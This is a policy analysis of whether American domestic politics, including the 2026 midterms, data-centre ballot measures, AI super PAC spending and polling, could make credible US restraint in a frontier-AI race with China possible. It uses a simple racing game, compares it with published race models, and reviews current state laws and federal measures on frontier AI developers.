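AI companies have helped persuade Washington that advances at the frontier of AI are valuable. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, gives several examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", meaning a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required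 safety tests before the release of powerful models. The website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

The pattern continued in replies to the Trump administration's request for comments on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and cited competition with China as a reason for looser copyright rules and more data centres. Anthropic and Google also appealed to competition with China or the rest of the world, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found what it calls AI nationalism in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 AI hearings, meaning the belief that American AI companies promote the country's values and interests by building their technology.

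Officials now use similar language. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

This is good evidence that companies promoted the story of a race and stood to profit from it, but weaker evidence that they caused American policy. China's State Council did announce in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer also cites reporters who heard President Biden's senior officials raise the Chinese threat in every background conversation, so at least some people in government seem to have sincerely believed in the threat. And some of the groups that shaped Biden's chip export limits were research institutes worried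 about advanced AI. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported two of them.

The story of a race with China may be misleading even if officials believe it. Transformer reports that AI+, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, focuses on spreading AI applications through the economy and mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the real race to build such systems is mostly between American companies. If Washington values gains from frontier AI partly because companies with a stake in the contest have exaggerated it, a government less dependent on those companies might value those gains less. It would still have to deal with security agencies that had reached their own view of the threat.

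The groups that favour racing also disagree about what winning means. Anthropic wants to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Phenomenal World reported that national security experts in Washington objected when the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. An official who thinks this way may care more about export sales than about a few months' lead at the frontier, but would probably still oppose a slowdown because American companies could lose customers. The present coalition could therefore come to value frontier gains somewhat less and still not want restraint.

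### A small model of the choice

A simple game can show how far domestic politics would have to move. The game is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary. Two governments each choose to race or to restrain their AI developers. Four quantities determine what a government gets:

- *g* is the gain from pulling ahead of a rival that restrains.
- *L* is the loss from falling behind a rival that races.
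- *r* is the shared danger when both race, such as a war or an AI catastrophe.
- *d* is the domestic cost of racing, such as lost votes, donors or allies in Congress.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government restrains | 0 | −*L* |
| Government races | *g* − *d* | −*r* − *d* |

Let *g* = 4, *L* = 10 and *r* = 3. The best policy then depends on the domestic cost.

| Domestic cost *d* | Payoff from racing if the rival restrains (restraint pays 0) | Payoff from racing if the rival races (restraint pays −10) | Best policy |
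|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −4 | Always race |
| 5 | −1 | −8 | Do what the rival does |
| 8 | −4 | −11 | Always restrain |

If each government faces a domestic penalty of 1 for racing, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and each gets −4, although each would have got 0 if both had shown restraint. If each faces a penalty of 5, they are in an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman derived such a game from the dangers of the race itself, but here it results from the domestic penalty.

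A government has reason to restrain itself when its rival does only if *d* is greater than *g*, which is 4. It has reason to resume racing when its rival races only if *d* is less than *L* − *r*, which is 7. Conditional restraint therefore requires a domestic cost between 4 and 7. With a weaker coalition, the government would still gain by cheating, and with a stronger one, its threat to resume racing would not be credible.

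Within this range, the government also needs to trust its rival. Let *p* be the probability, in the government's judgment, that the rival will restrain. If the government restrains, its average payoff is −(1 − *p*)*L*. If it races, its average payoff is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*r* − *d*. The two are equal when *p* reaches

*p*\* = (*L* − *r* − *d*) / (*L* − *r* − *g*).

With a domestic cost of 5, *p*\* is 2/3, so the government restrains itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 2/3. At a cost of 6, *p*\* falls to 1/3. At a cost just above 4, the government would need to be almost certain of its rival's restraint. Inspections could provide some of this confidence, and less would be needed from them if the domestic coalition were strong.

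Beijing can judge an American offer the same way. If it knows that Washington's domestic cost is 1, it should expect Washington to race whatever China does and ignore the offer. If Beijing can see that the cost has risen to 5, Washington has a selfish reason to keep its promise as long as it trusts China to do the same.

### Why wanting the next model less is not enough

Suppose that the government loses interest in pulling ahead, so that *g* falls from 4 to 0.5, while racing still costs it only 1 at home. It no longer wants to exploit a restrained rival. But *p*\* is about 0.92, so it will still race unless it is at least about 92% sure that its rival will show restraint. Compared with racing, restraint makes it only 0.5 better off if the rival is also restrained, but 6 worse off if the rival races. The government would therefore race mostly out of fear, as realists argue.

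To calm that fear, the government would have to see falling behind as less harmful. If *L* fell from 10 to 5 as well, *p*\* would drop to 2/3. Doubts about the race narrative might lower *L*, as might confidence that nuclear weapons would still keep the country safe. *L* could instead rise if leads compound. With *g* back at 4 and a domestic cost of 5, raising *L* from 10 to 15 would raise *p*\* from 2/3 to 7/8.

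Different members of a coalition would affect different parts of the calculation. Workers and residents near data centres might raise *d* if they blamed the government for new training runs. People worried about catastrophe might also raise *d*, and might persuade officials that *r* was larger. At a domestic cost of 5, an increase in *r* from 3 to 4 would reduce *p*\* to 1/2. A coalition that only reduced AI companies' influence would lower *g*, which would probably achieve the least.

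### A rival that has not changed

A domestic change in the United States would not alter China's payoffs. Suppose the United States now loses 5 at home by racing, while China still gains 4 from pulling ahead and loses only 1 at home. If the United States restrains itself, China gets 3 by racing and 0 by restraining itself too. China would do best to accept the American offer and race in secret. If the United States failed to notice, it would lose 10. If it noticed and resumed racing, it would lose 8 and China would lose 4.

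Before the realignment, both governments would have raced and received −4. They still race, but the American government is now worse off because racing hurts it more at home. Its offer was sincere, and Beijing may have believed it. But one side's credible offer cannot produce an agreement if the other side gains more from cheating than it loses at home. Either politics in China would have to change too, or penalties for cheating would have to make up the difference.

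A domestic cost of 8 would make the problem worse, because the United States would show restraint even if it caught China racing. This would do no harm if China were also in an assurance game, since China would then prefer restraint as well. But if China wanted to pull ahead, it could race without fear of an American response.

American voters could avoid this trap by punishing a president for racing only when China restrained. If the domestic penalty for racing were 8 when China restrained and 1 when China raced, Washington would match whatever China did, and it would restrain if it thought China was more than 60 percent likely to restrain.

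### How published models compare

The closest well-known model is in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). Two states compete to be the first to deploy a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. As they learn more about it, they can deploy their most capable version, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and each gets −1 if there is a disaster. Stafford and colleagues call *e* enmity, and it has much the same role as *L* in the simple game. Their model leaves out the cost of effort and has nothing that corresponds to *d*. A realignment could be represented in it as a reduction in enmity.

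Stafford and colleagues find that reducing enmity never raises the risk of disaster in their main results, which are for the safest outcome the two states could settle on. They note that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners on safety just because the United States was developing a new weapon, whereas Russia might. This supports the idea that lowering the fear of falling behind would help. But reducing enmity would be difficult in American politics, because a coalition formed around jobs and electricity bills has no particular reason to feel friendlier towards China.

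They assume that a shared disaster is worse than losing the race. The simple game can fit this assumption even though *r* is 3 and *L* is 10, because *r* is an average over what might happen. It could stand for a 15 percent chance of a disaster with a harm of 20, twice the harm of falling behind.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can backfire. In one numerical example, both states always deploy their most capable version if the risk of disaster from each attempt is below about 17 percent, and are more cautious above that. Similarly, if safety research cut *r* from 3 to 1 in the simple game, a government with a domestic cost of 5 would restrain only if *p* were at least 4/5, up from 2/3. A coalition that paid for successful safety research might therefore find an agreement harder to reach, although racing would also do less damage.

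*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* sorts the possibilities into four worlds. In preemption, governments always race, and in trust, they match each other. In safe harmony, both pause. In subversion, a leader pauses out of caution while a laggard races to overtake it, much as China exploits the United States in the example above. States move between these worlds mainly when they change their view of how bad uncontrolled AI would be. A smaller advantage for the winner also leaves more room for a joint pause. Preemption is more likely when the two sides are nearly equal, so a shrinking American lead could cancel out some of the effect of a new coalition.

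The simple game has only two players, but other states could also race, and so could companies that ignored their governments. If a government had three rivals, each with an independent 90 percent chance of showing restraint, the chance that all three would do so would be only 73 percent. That would be enough at a domestic cost of 5 but not at 4.5. Stafford and colleagues extended their model to more than two players and found that their main results still held.

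Governments also choose repeatedly, so the payoffs from a single round can be misleading. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players get 2 each in a round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. But the danger from unsafe development builds up over the race, and if its maximum is above about 13 percent, the players do better overall when both develop safely. Unsafe development is still tempting in every round. Repeated choices would also let a government slow down a little, watch its rival, and then decide whether to slow down further.

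Finally, the simple game treats the values of *g* and *L* as known, but neither side can be sure who is ahead or how much a lead is worth. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Fast detection of cheating would lower both *g* and *L*, so a government could offer conditional restraint with a smaller change in its domestic politics. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that the first state to break an agreement might have only about an even chance of winning the race if the other side noticed quickly. Suppose a state valued winning at twice the value of cooperation, and losing at nothing. With even odds, it would gain nothing on average by cheating, and any risk of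 catastrophe would make cheating worse than cooperating.

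## Has American politics shifted enough to matter?

AI played almost no part in the American presidential election of 2024. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, candidates campaigned on it and dozens of towns voted on data centres. A realignment that could make American restraint credible should be visible in five places: public opinion, the leaders of both parties, campaign money, control of office, and demands specifically about frontier development. Opinion and control of office have moved furthest. The demands have moved least, because most still concern data centres, jobs and safety rules, and few concern training stronger models.

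### What voters decided in November

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly credits voters' anger over data centres. By 5 November, Democrats also had a net gain of 262 state legislative seats and control of at least 50 of the country's 99 state chambers, their first majority of chambers since before the 2010 elections (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

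Voters decided on data centres more directly in local ballot measures on 3 November, when the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 contests. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 measures that favoured development. The one loss for the opposing side was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other large projects. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted 46 wins for the opposing side in 47 contests in 2026 up to 13 November, with four more votes due in December.

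These results are lopsided, but the places that voted were not a representative sample of the country. By Bonatesta's list, 21 of the 41 contests were in Ohio, and nine of the measures were non-binding. Data centre measures probably also reach the ballot most often where a particular project has already angered people. Still, the opposition seems to cross party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that the places that restricted data centres showed little difference between Democrats and Republicans (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

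Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, gave a very different number at the same event. He said AI was "literally the bottom option" in post-election polling, with 1 percent saying it drove their vote. Yet when the pollsters asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

The two findings are compatible, since a voter can reject a data centre and choose a senator for other reasons on the same ballot. The 1 percent matters more than the 40 wins for the credibility of restraint, because a president has little to fear from an issue that decides few votes. But the 1 percent may understate AI's influence, because an issue can shape what voters think of a candidate without being their main reason for choosing one. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania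 evidently thought so, and both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so their results are weak evidence of whether the change helped.

### Where the AI money went

Much of the industry's political money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined total for AI and cryptocurrency super PACs at $250 million.

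The AI money came from two opposed networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

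The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, in its largest effort. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's spending did not produce a nominee who opposed AI safety rules.

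In the general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. White found that candidates backed by AI and crypto super PACs won every safe race, but that most of the PACs' money in competitive races went to losers. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million.

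These defeats are only weak evidence that voters have turned against the AI industry. Sledge calculated in late October that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Their advertisements also largely avoided AI, as Curi (2026) noted in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. Voters who saw them had little reason to connect a candidate with the AI industry, and Republicans were losing in much of the country anyway. The avoidance of AI is stronger evidence than the defeats, because it suggests that the industry's own strategists thought the subject would lose their candidates votes.

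Money can also influence politicians without winning elections. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could attract $8 million in opposition. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company among many other interests, gave more than $400 million in the midterms, about five times what all the AI super PACs spent. But the industry's donors no longer all support the same side. A politician who supports AI safety rules can now raise money from the AI industry too, though from a company that also wants to keep training frontier models.

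### What the polls asked

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, but the size of the majority depends on the question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly |
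| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether US companies should stop or slow work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace or go faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
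| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI in the US is moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace | 59% too quickly |

Only Quinnipiac and CBS asked what companies should do about development. Fox asked about the use of AI, which is closer to deployment. The Quinnipiac and CBS results are 22 points apart, and part of the gap probably comes from Quinnipiac's wording, which ties the slowdown to a safety evaluation and so makes it sound temporary and reasonable. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

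Party differences also depend on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. CBS asked what companies should do, which matters more for a restraint offer, and 68 percent of Democrats but only 41 percent of Republicans wanted them to slow down or stop.

The realignment is incomplete because voters do not yet associate AI with either party. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 23 percent of adults trust Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trust Republicans more, and 39 percent trust neither to do a good job. Only 31 percent approve of President Trump's handling of AI, which gives Democrats an opportunity they have not taken.

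Americans also seem to care more about controlling AI than about beating China. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent are concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86 percent support independent safety standards for AI companies.

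But most Americans think it is important for the United States to lead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Gallup found that 79 percent think it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) better shows how strongly people feel. In June, 43 percent of 3,488 adults called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent called it somewhat important, and 22 percent said it mattered little or not at all. The first two groups total 77 percent, close to Gallup's figure, but nearly half of that support is lukewarm. Among Republicans, 54 percent called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34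 percent of Democrats. The age gap was wider, with 56 percent of those 65 and over giving that answer and 26 percent of those under 30. If young people keep their views as they age, which they may not, voters will place less value on a frontier gain.

### Would voters slow down if China did not?

Several pollsters have asked about the trade-off between AI safety and staying ahead of China. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if this might give China the lead, and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In an earlier survey by the same firm, a majority also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China down. People evidently want both safety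 and the lead, but most prefer safety when they have to choose. Gallup found much the same preference.

Answers vary with how the question is worded. In a Politico poll from September, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, by contrast, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 favoured rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The Fox result is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people will say they oppose being careful.

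Stricter rules also don't necessarily slow the training of new models. Politico's question about slowing down is closer to an offer of restraint, and the public is divided on it.

None of these questions covers conditional restraint. Pollsters could usefully ask people whether they would support slowing frontier development if inspectors confirmed that China was slowing too, and whether they would want to resume if China cheated. In the simple game described earlier, a domestic penalty for racing works best if it is high while China holds back and low when China races. If the majority that Swartz describes would oppose racing even while China pulled ahead, Washington could not credibly threaten to resume. The Politico split suggests that many voters would tolerate resuming, which would help deter Chinese cheating.

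Voters' beliefs about the race are also shaky. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. The Commerce Department, by contrast, found that China's DeepSeek trailed the United States by about eight months. A president who wanted to resume racing could probably persuade many people that China was ahead, whether or not it was true.

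### Opposing a data centre is different from wanting slower AI

A family that votes against a data centre because it fears higher electricity bills may still want America to have the best AI, as long as the data centre is built somewhere else. Its vote makes advances in frontier AI more expensive without making the government value them less. The same is true of objections to water use, noise or the loss of farmland.

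Enough local refusals of data centres could slow frontier development, whatever the voters intended. In a conversation published by ChinaTalk, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, says that the United States is running short of sites where a data centre can get power quickly. But he adds that companies could build in allied countries, and that Australia could host several gigawatts fairly soon. A company short of chips could also keep its training runs going by serving fewer customers.

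Slower construction of this kind would be a poor basis for a bargain with Beijing. Washington could not offer it as a concession, because the towns had already imposed their bans. If China cheated by resuming training, Washington could not quickly speed construction up again, because the towns would not lift their bans in response.

The best-known national proposal has a related problem. *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a moratorium on data centre construction until strong regulations are in place. A national moratorium would be harder to avoid than a local one, but existing data centres could go on training models, and the moratorium would end once Congress had regulated AI, regardless of what China was doing. Leicht likewise describes the moratoriums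 under discussion as pauses on construction, not on AI development.

Concerns about electricity and water explain only part of the opposition. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Hearing that data centres supported GPS and Netflix did little to persuade some of them, since those services already worked. Persily thinks broader anxieties about AI affect how people see the buildings, though he warns against dismissing their practical objections as irrational. Leicht similarly thinks people project onto data centres their unease about how technology is changing their lives.

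A politician could try to turn that unease into a demand for slower frontier development. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and linked it to jobs and the cost of living. He also proposed a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence. A coalition for restraint would need this kind of connection, but it was unusual. Curi could list only a handful of candidates who might form a bloc for stronger AI safeguards in Congress. One of them, Matt Little in Minnesota, mainly added his support to calls for a ban on data centre construction.

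### Who could form a coalition for restraint?

Workers are probably the largest group that might join. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, met young union members in Michigan who worried about the careers they were beginning. Leicht expects that even small, concentrated job losses would become a national issue, especially if they fell on young graduates, because many parents could imagine it happening to their own children.

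But Leicht doubts that workers would demand slower development. If unemployment reached 10 percent, he expects people to be angry that AI was suddenly everywhere and to want limits on where employers could use it. Laboratories could then keep their models in-house and still use them to build better ones. For someone worried about losing control of AI, that might be worse than today's situation, because outsiders would see the least of the most dangerous systems.

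The populist right shares some of these complaints. Leicht describes AI as a convenient symbol for populists in both parties, who can use it to attack rich technology executives, coastal elites and the destruction of ordinary jobs together. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, went further in October 2025 by signing the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support.

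So far, the populist right has not changed Trump's position. In September he rejected calls for a slowdown, though he also said that the country could have guardrails. His voters are the group most concerned about staying ahead of China. A Republican who wanted restraint would find it easier to criticise technology companies than to ask for an agreement with Beijing.

Some security hawks may provide the argument such a Republican would need. Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known for hawkish views on China, said on a podcast in July 2026 that a treaty with China would "have to be on the table". NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* sets out his reasoning, which does not depend on trusting Beijing. The US government had just kept two powerful American models off the market while it assessed their risks. Harris thought such caution was justified in principle, because nobody knows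 how to stop people from getting around a model's safeguards, and he was certain that China would do so. But if Washington routinely delays American models, China can use the time to catch up. Harris concluded that the United States must either agree to a verifiable treaty or "degrade, deter, disrupt" China's ability to build AI through what he calls sub-threshold warfare, meaning hostile acts short of open war.

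This is close to conditional restraint, since Harris wants American caution only if it does not let China get ahead. He also concedes that verifying a treaty would be very hard. But one analyst's remark on a podcast is weak evidence of a movement, and others with similar concerns reach a different conclusion. McGuire supports testing AI models before release, but he also wants to deny China American chips and maximise the American lead. He thinks a large lead gives the country room to regulate at home. He calls a "draconian pause" politically unsustainable, and would probably oppose any agreement that let China catch up.

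Safety researchers have been asking for restraint the longest, but they are few, and their recent allies do not all want the same thing. In November 2026 the technology news site The Next Web reported, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, on a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. The Center reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November in its newsletter, *AISN #86*. People at opposite ends of the debate could agree that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings, but accelerationists did not endorse a slowdown by signing, so the statement is better evidence of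 distrust of Anthropic than of a coalition for restraint.

In a conversation with ChinaTalk, Leicht is fairly pessimistic about whether these groups can work together. He argues that they all dislike AI but would design a pause differently and care about different parts of it. He thinks a slowdown in data centre construction could attract a broad populist base and some moderates. He also thinks a planned, coordinated shift of computing power away from training might be good policy, but that an indefinite pause would crash the stock market, and no government would want to be responsible for that.

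Leicht also suggests a way for policy to shift without a mass movement. Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, became involved in AI policy because AI's hacking abilities frightened them. An administration that had promised to do almost nothing about AI then intervened forcefully. Officials who change their minds can lower the value that a government places on the next model faster than an election can. But Beijing would have little reason to expect the change to last, since their successors might not share those fears.

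### Realignment, backlash or anger at big companies?

People who expect a lasting realignment think the midterms were only the start. McGuire predicts AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, because voters will personally feel its effects on jobs and security. Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, compares the present to the Industrial Revolution, which caused decades of conflict over work and wealth. The age gap in the Pew survey fits this view. So does the mix of voters who opposed data centres, because new coalitions often begin with issues that divide the old ones.

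But much of this is a forecast of harms that have not yet happened on a large scale. The polls do not show a clear trend either. The share saying AI is moving too quickly was 59 percent in January's Fox poll and 71 percent in October's Economist poll, but the questions were different. Change Research, which asked similar questions in 2025 and 2026, found majority support for stricter rules both times.

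The midterm results could instead reflect a temporary backlash. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Democrats could have won Congress even if AI had not been an issue. Some of the anger might fade if companies paid for their own electricity and moved to places where people wanted them. Mamo warns against treating the local votes as a national mandate, because parts of the country still want the investment. Leicht said in August that the hacking scares, the protests and the rapid spread of AI might combine into one large political issue, or might be "three separate stories that will die three separate deaths".

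The third possibility, that voters are angry at large companies generally, fits the post-election polling best. Respondents grouped AI companies with health insurers and drug makers. Persily traces some of the hostility to older distrust of technology companies, especially social media. Mamo said the voters he met felt the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI was doing.

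Anger of this kind can last for decades, but it would lead voters to favour policies such as higher taxes, liability for harm and limits on electricity use, all of which a government could adopt while continuing to race. The government might even take over frontier development, which would satisfy voters who dislike technology billionaires but alarm Beijing. The anger could still help a restraint offer indirectly by weakening the companies' opposition to rules that bind them.

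These readings are compatible. The evidence so far shows that Americans have become willing to restrict AI companies and that politicians in both parties have noticed. It is much less clear that either party now cares less about being ahead of China. The next presidential primaries would provide better evidence. If candidates in both parties promised limits on training, survived the industry's spending and kept those promises after a frightening Chinese advance, Beijing would have good reason to think that American politics had changed.

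### What the new Congress can do before 2029

The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. During those two years, Democrats can hold hearings, summon company executives, demand documents from agencies and write the first drafts of spending bills, which could fund AI inspectors or put conditions on the Pentagon's purchases from AI companies. A Senate majority can also refuse to confirm officials.

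Passing a law to slow frontier development would be much harder. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. Only the president can negotiate restraint with China, and two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve any treaty. The elections have therefore strengthened the people most likely to support restraint without giving them the power to propose it abroad.

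Congress may still be able to pass AI legislation. Leicht expects the midterms to convince both parties that they must act on AI before the next election, which would make 2027 the best opportunity for legislation. The easiest bills to pass would cover issues on which the parties already agree, such as protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. These bills might include testing or reporting requirements that would later help enforce an international agreement, even if nobody voted for them for that reason.

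The election may also have increased the domestic political risk of racing, but the president does not bear most of it. The Constitution bars Trump from running again, so voters can punish him only through his party. Republican members of Congress and candidates for 2028 have more to lose, and they could press him to accept limits. Until they do, Beijing faces a president who still says he wants to win the AI race, even though Congress has become more hostile to AI companies.

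## Can the US government bind its own AI companies?

A president who agreed with Beijing to slow frontier AI would have to make American companies slow down. In June 2026, an order from the Trump administration led Anthropic to take two of its most capable models offline the same day. But no American law currently limits how fast a company may train its next model, and companies can withdraw their voluntary promises.

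### What it would take to control a training run

An official needs legal authority to order a company to stop a training run, because the company could otherwise challenge the order in court. That authority might have to cover research as well as chips. Barnett thinks a government would have to restrict some AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months, since better methods let companies do more with the same hardware. Such restrictions would be especially hard to impose in the United States, where the First Amendment protects research publications as speech. Whether it also protects the development of language models is an open question.

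The government also has to know what the companies are training. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

To limit the pace of progress, officials need a way to measure it. They can count compute fairly easily, but Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the low end, a company that stayed under a fixed compute cap for two years could then train a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start.

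Test scores track ability more directly. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one index, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. But its 90 percent confidence interval for o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, is about 5 points wide, or more than four months of progress. An inspector using such an index could easily miss a company that went slightly too fast, and would get the scores only after training was over.

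Enforcement requires inspectors and a penalty larger than the gain from cheating. Maximum state fines for frontier developers start at $1 million. Meta invested $72 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, according to CSIS, or about $1 million every seven minutes.

A rival will also worry about the government's own projects. A law that bound only private companies would leave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies free to train models themselves. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes. A refusal would do damage even if a state was hiding nothing, because other states could not confirm that.

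Finally, the rules have to last as long as the agreement. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, while a statute stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down.

### What the current rules require

Three state laws, one executive order and one voluntary accord apply to frontier developers in late 2026, but none limits the pace of training.

| Instrument | Start | What companies must do, or have promised to do | Legally binding? |
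|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo independent audits every year from 2028 | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release to other partners | No |
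| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Set up internal controls, an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |

SB 53 was the first state law to deal specifically with frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of the stronger SB 1047. The California Legislature's analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light-touch. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reports that earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems. The state's attorney general enforces SB 53 through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025) of up to $1 million (BillTrack50).

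SB 53 could affect training indirectly. It penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, so a company whose framework promised a pause under certain conditions would have a legal reason to pause. But the company writes the framework and can revise it.

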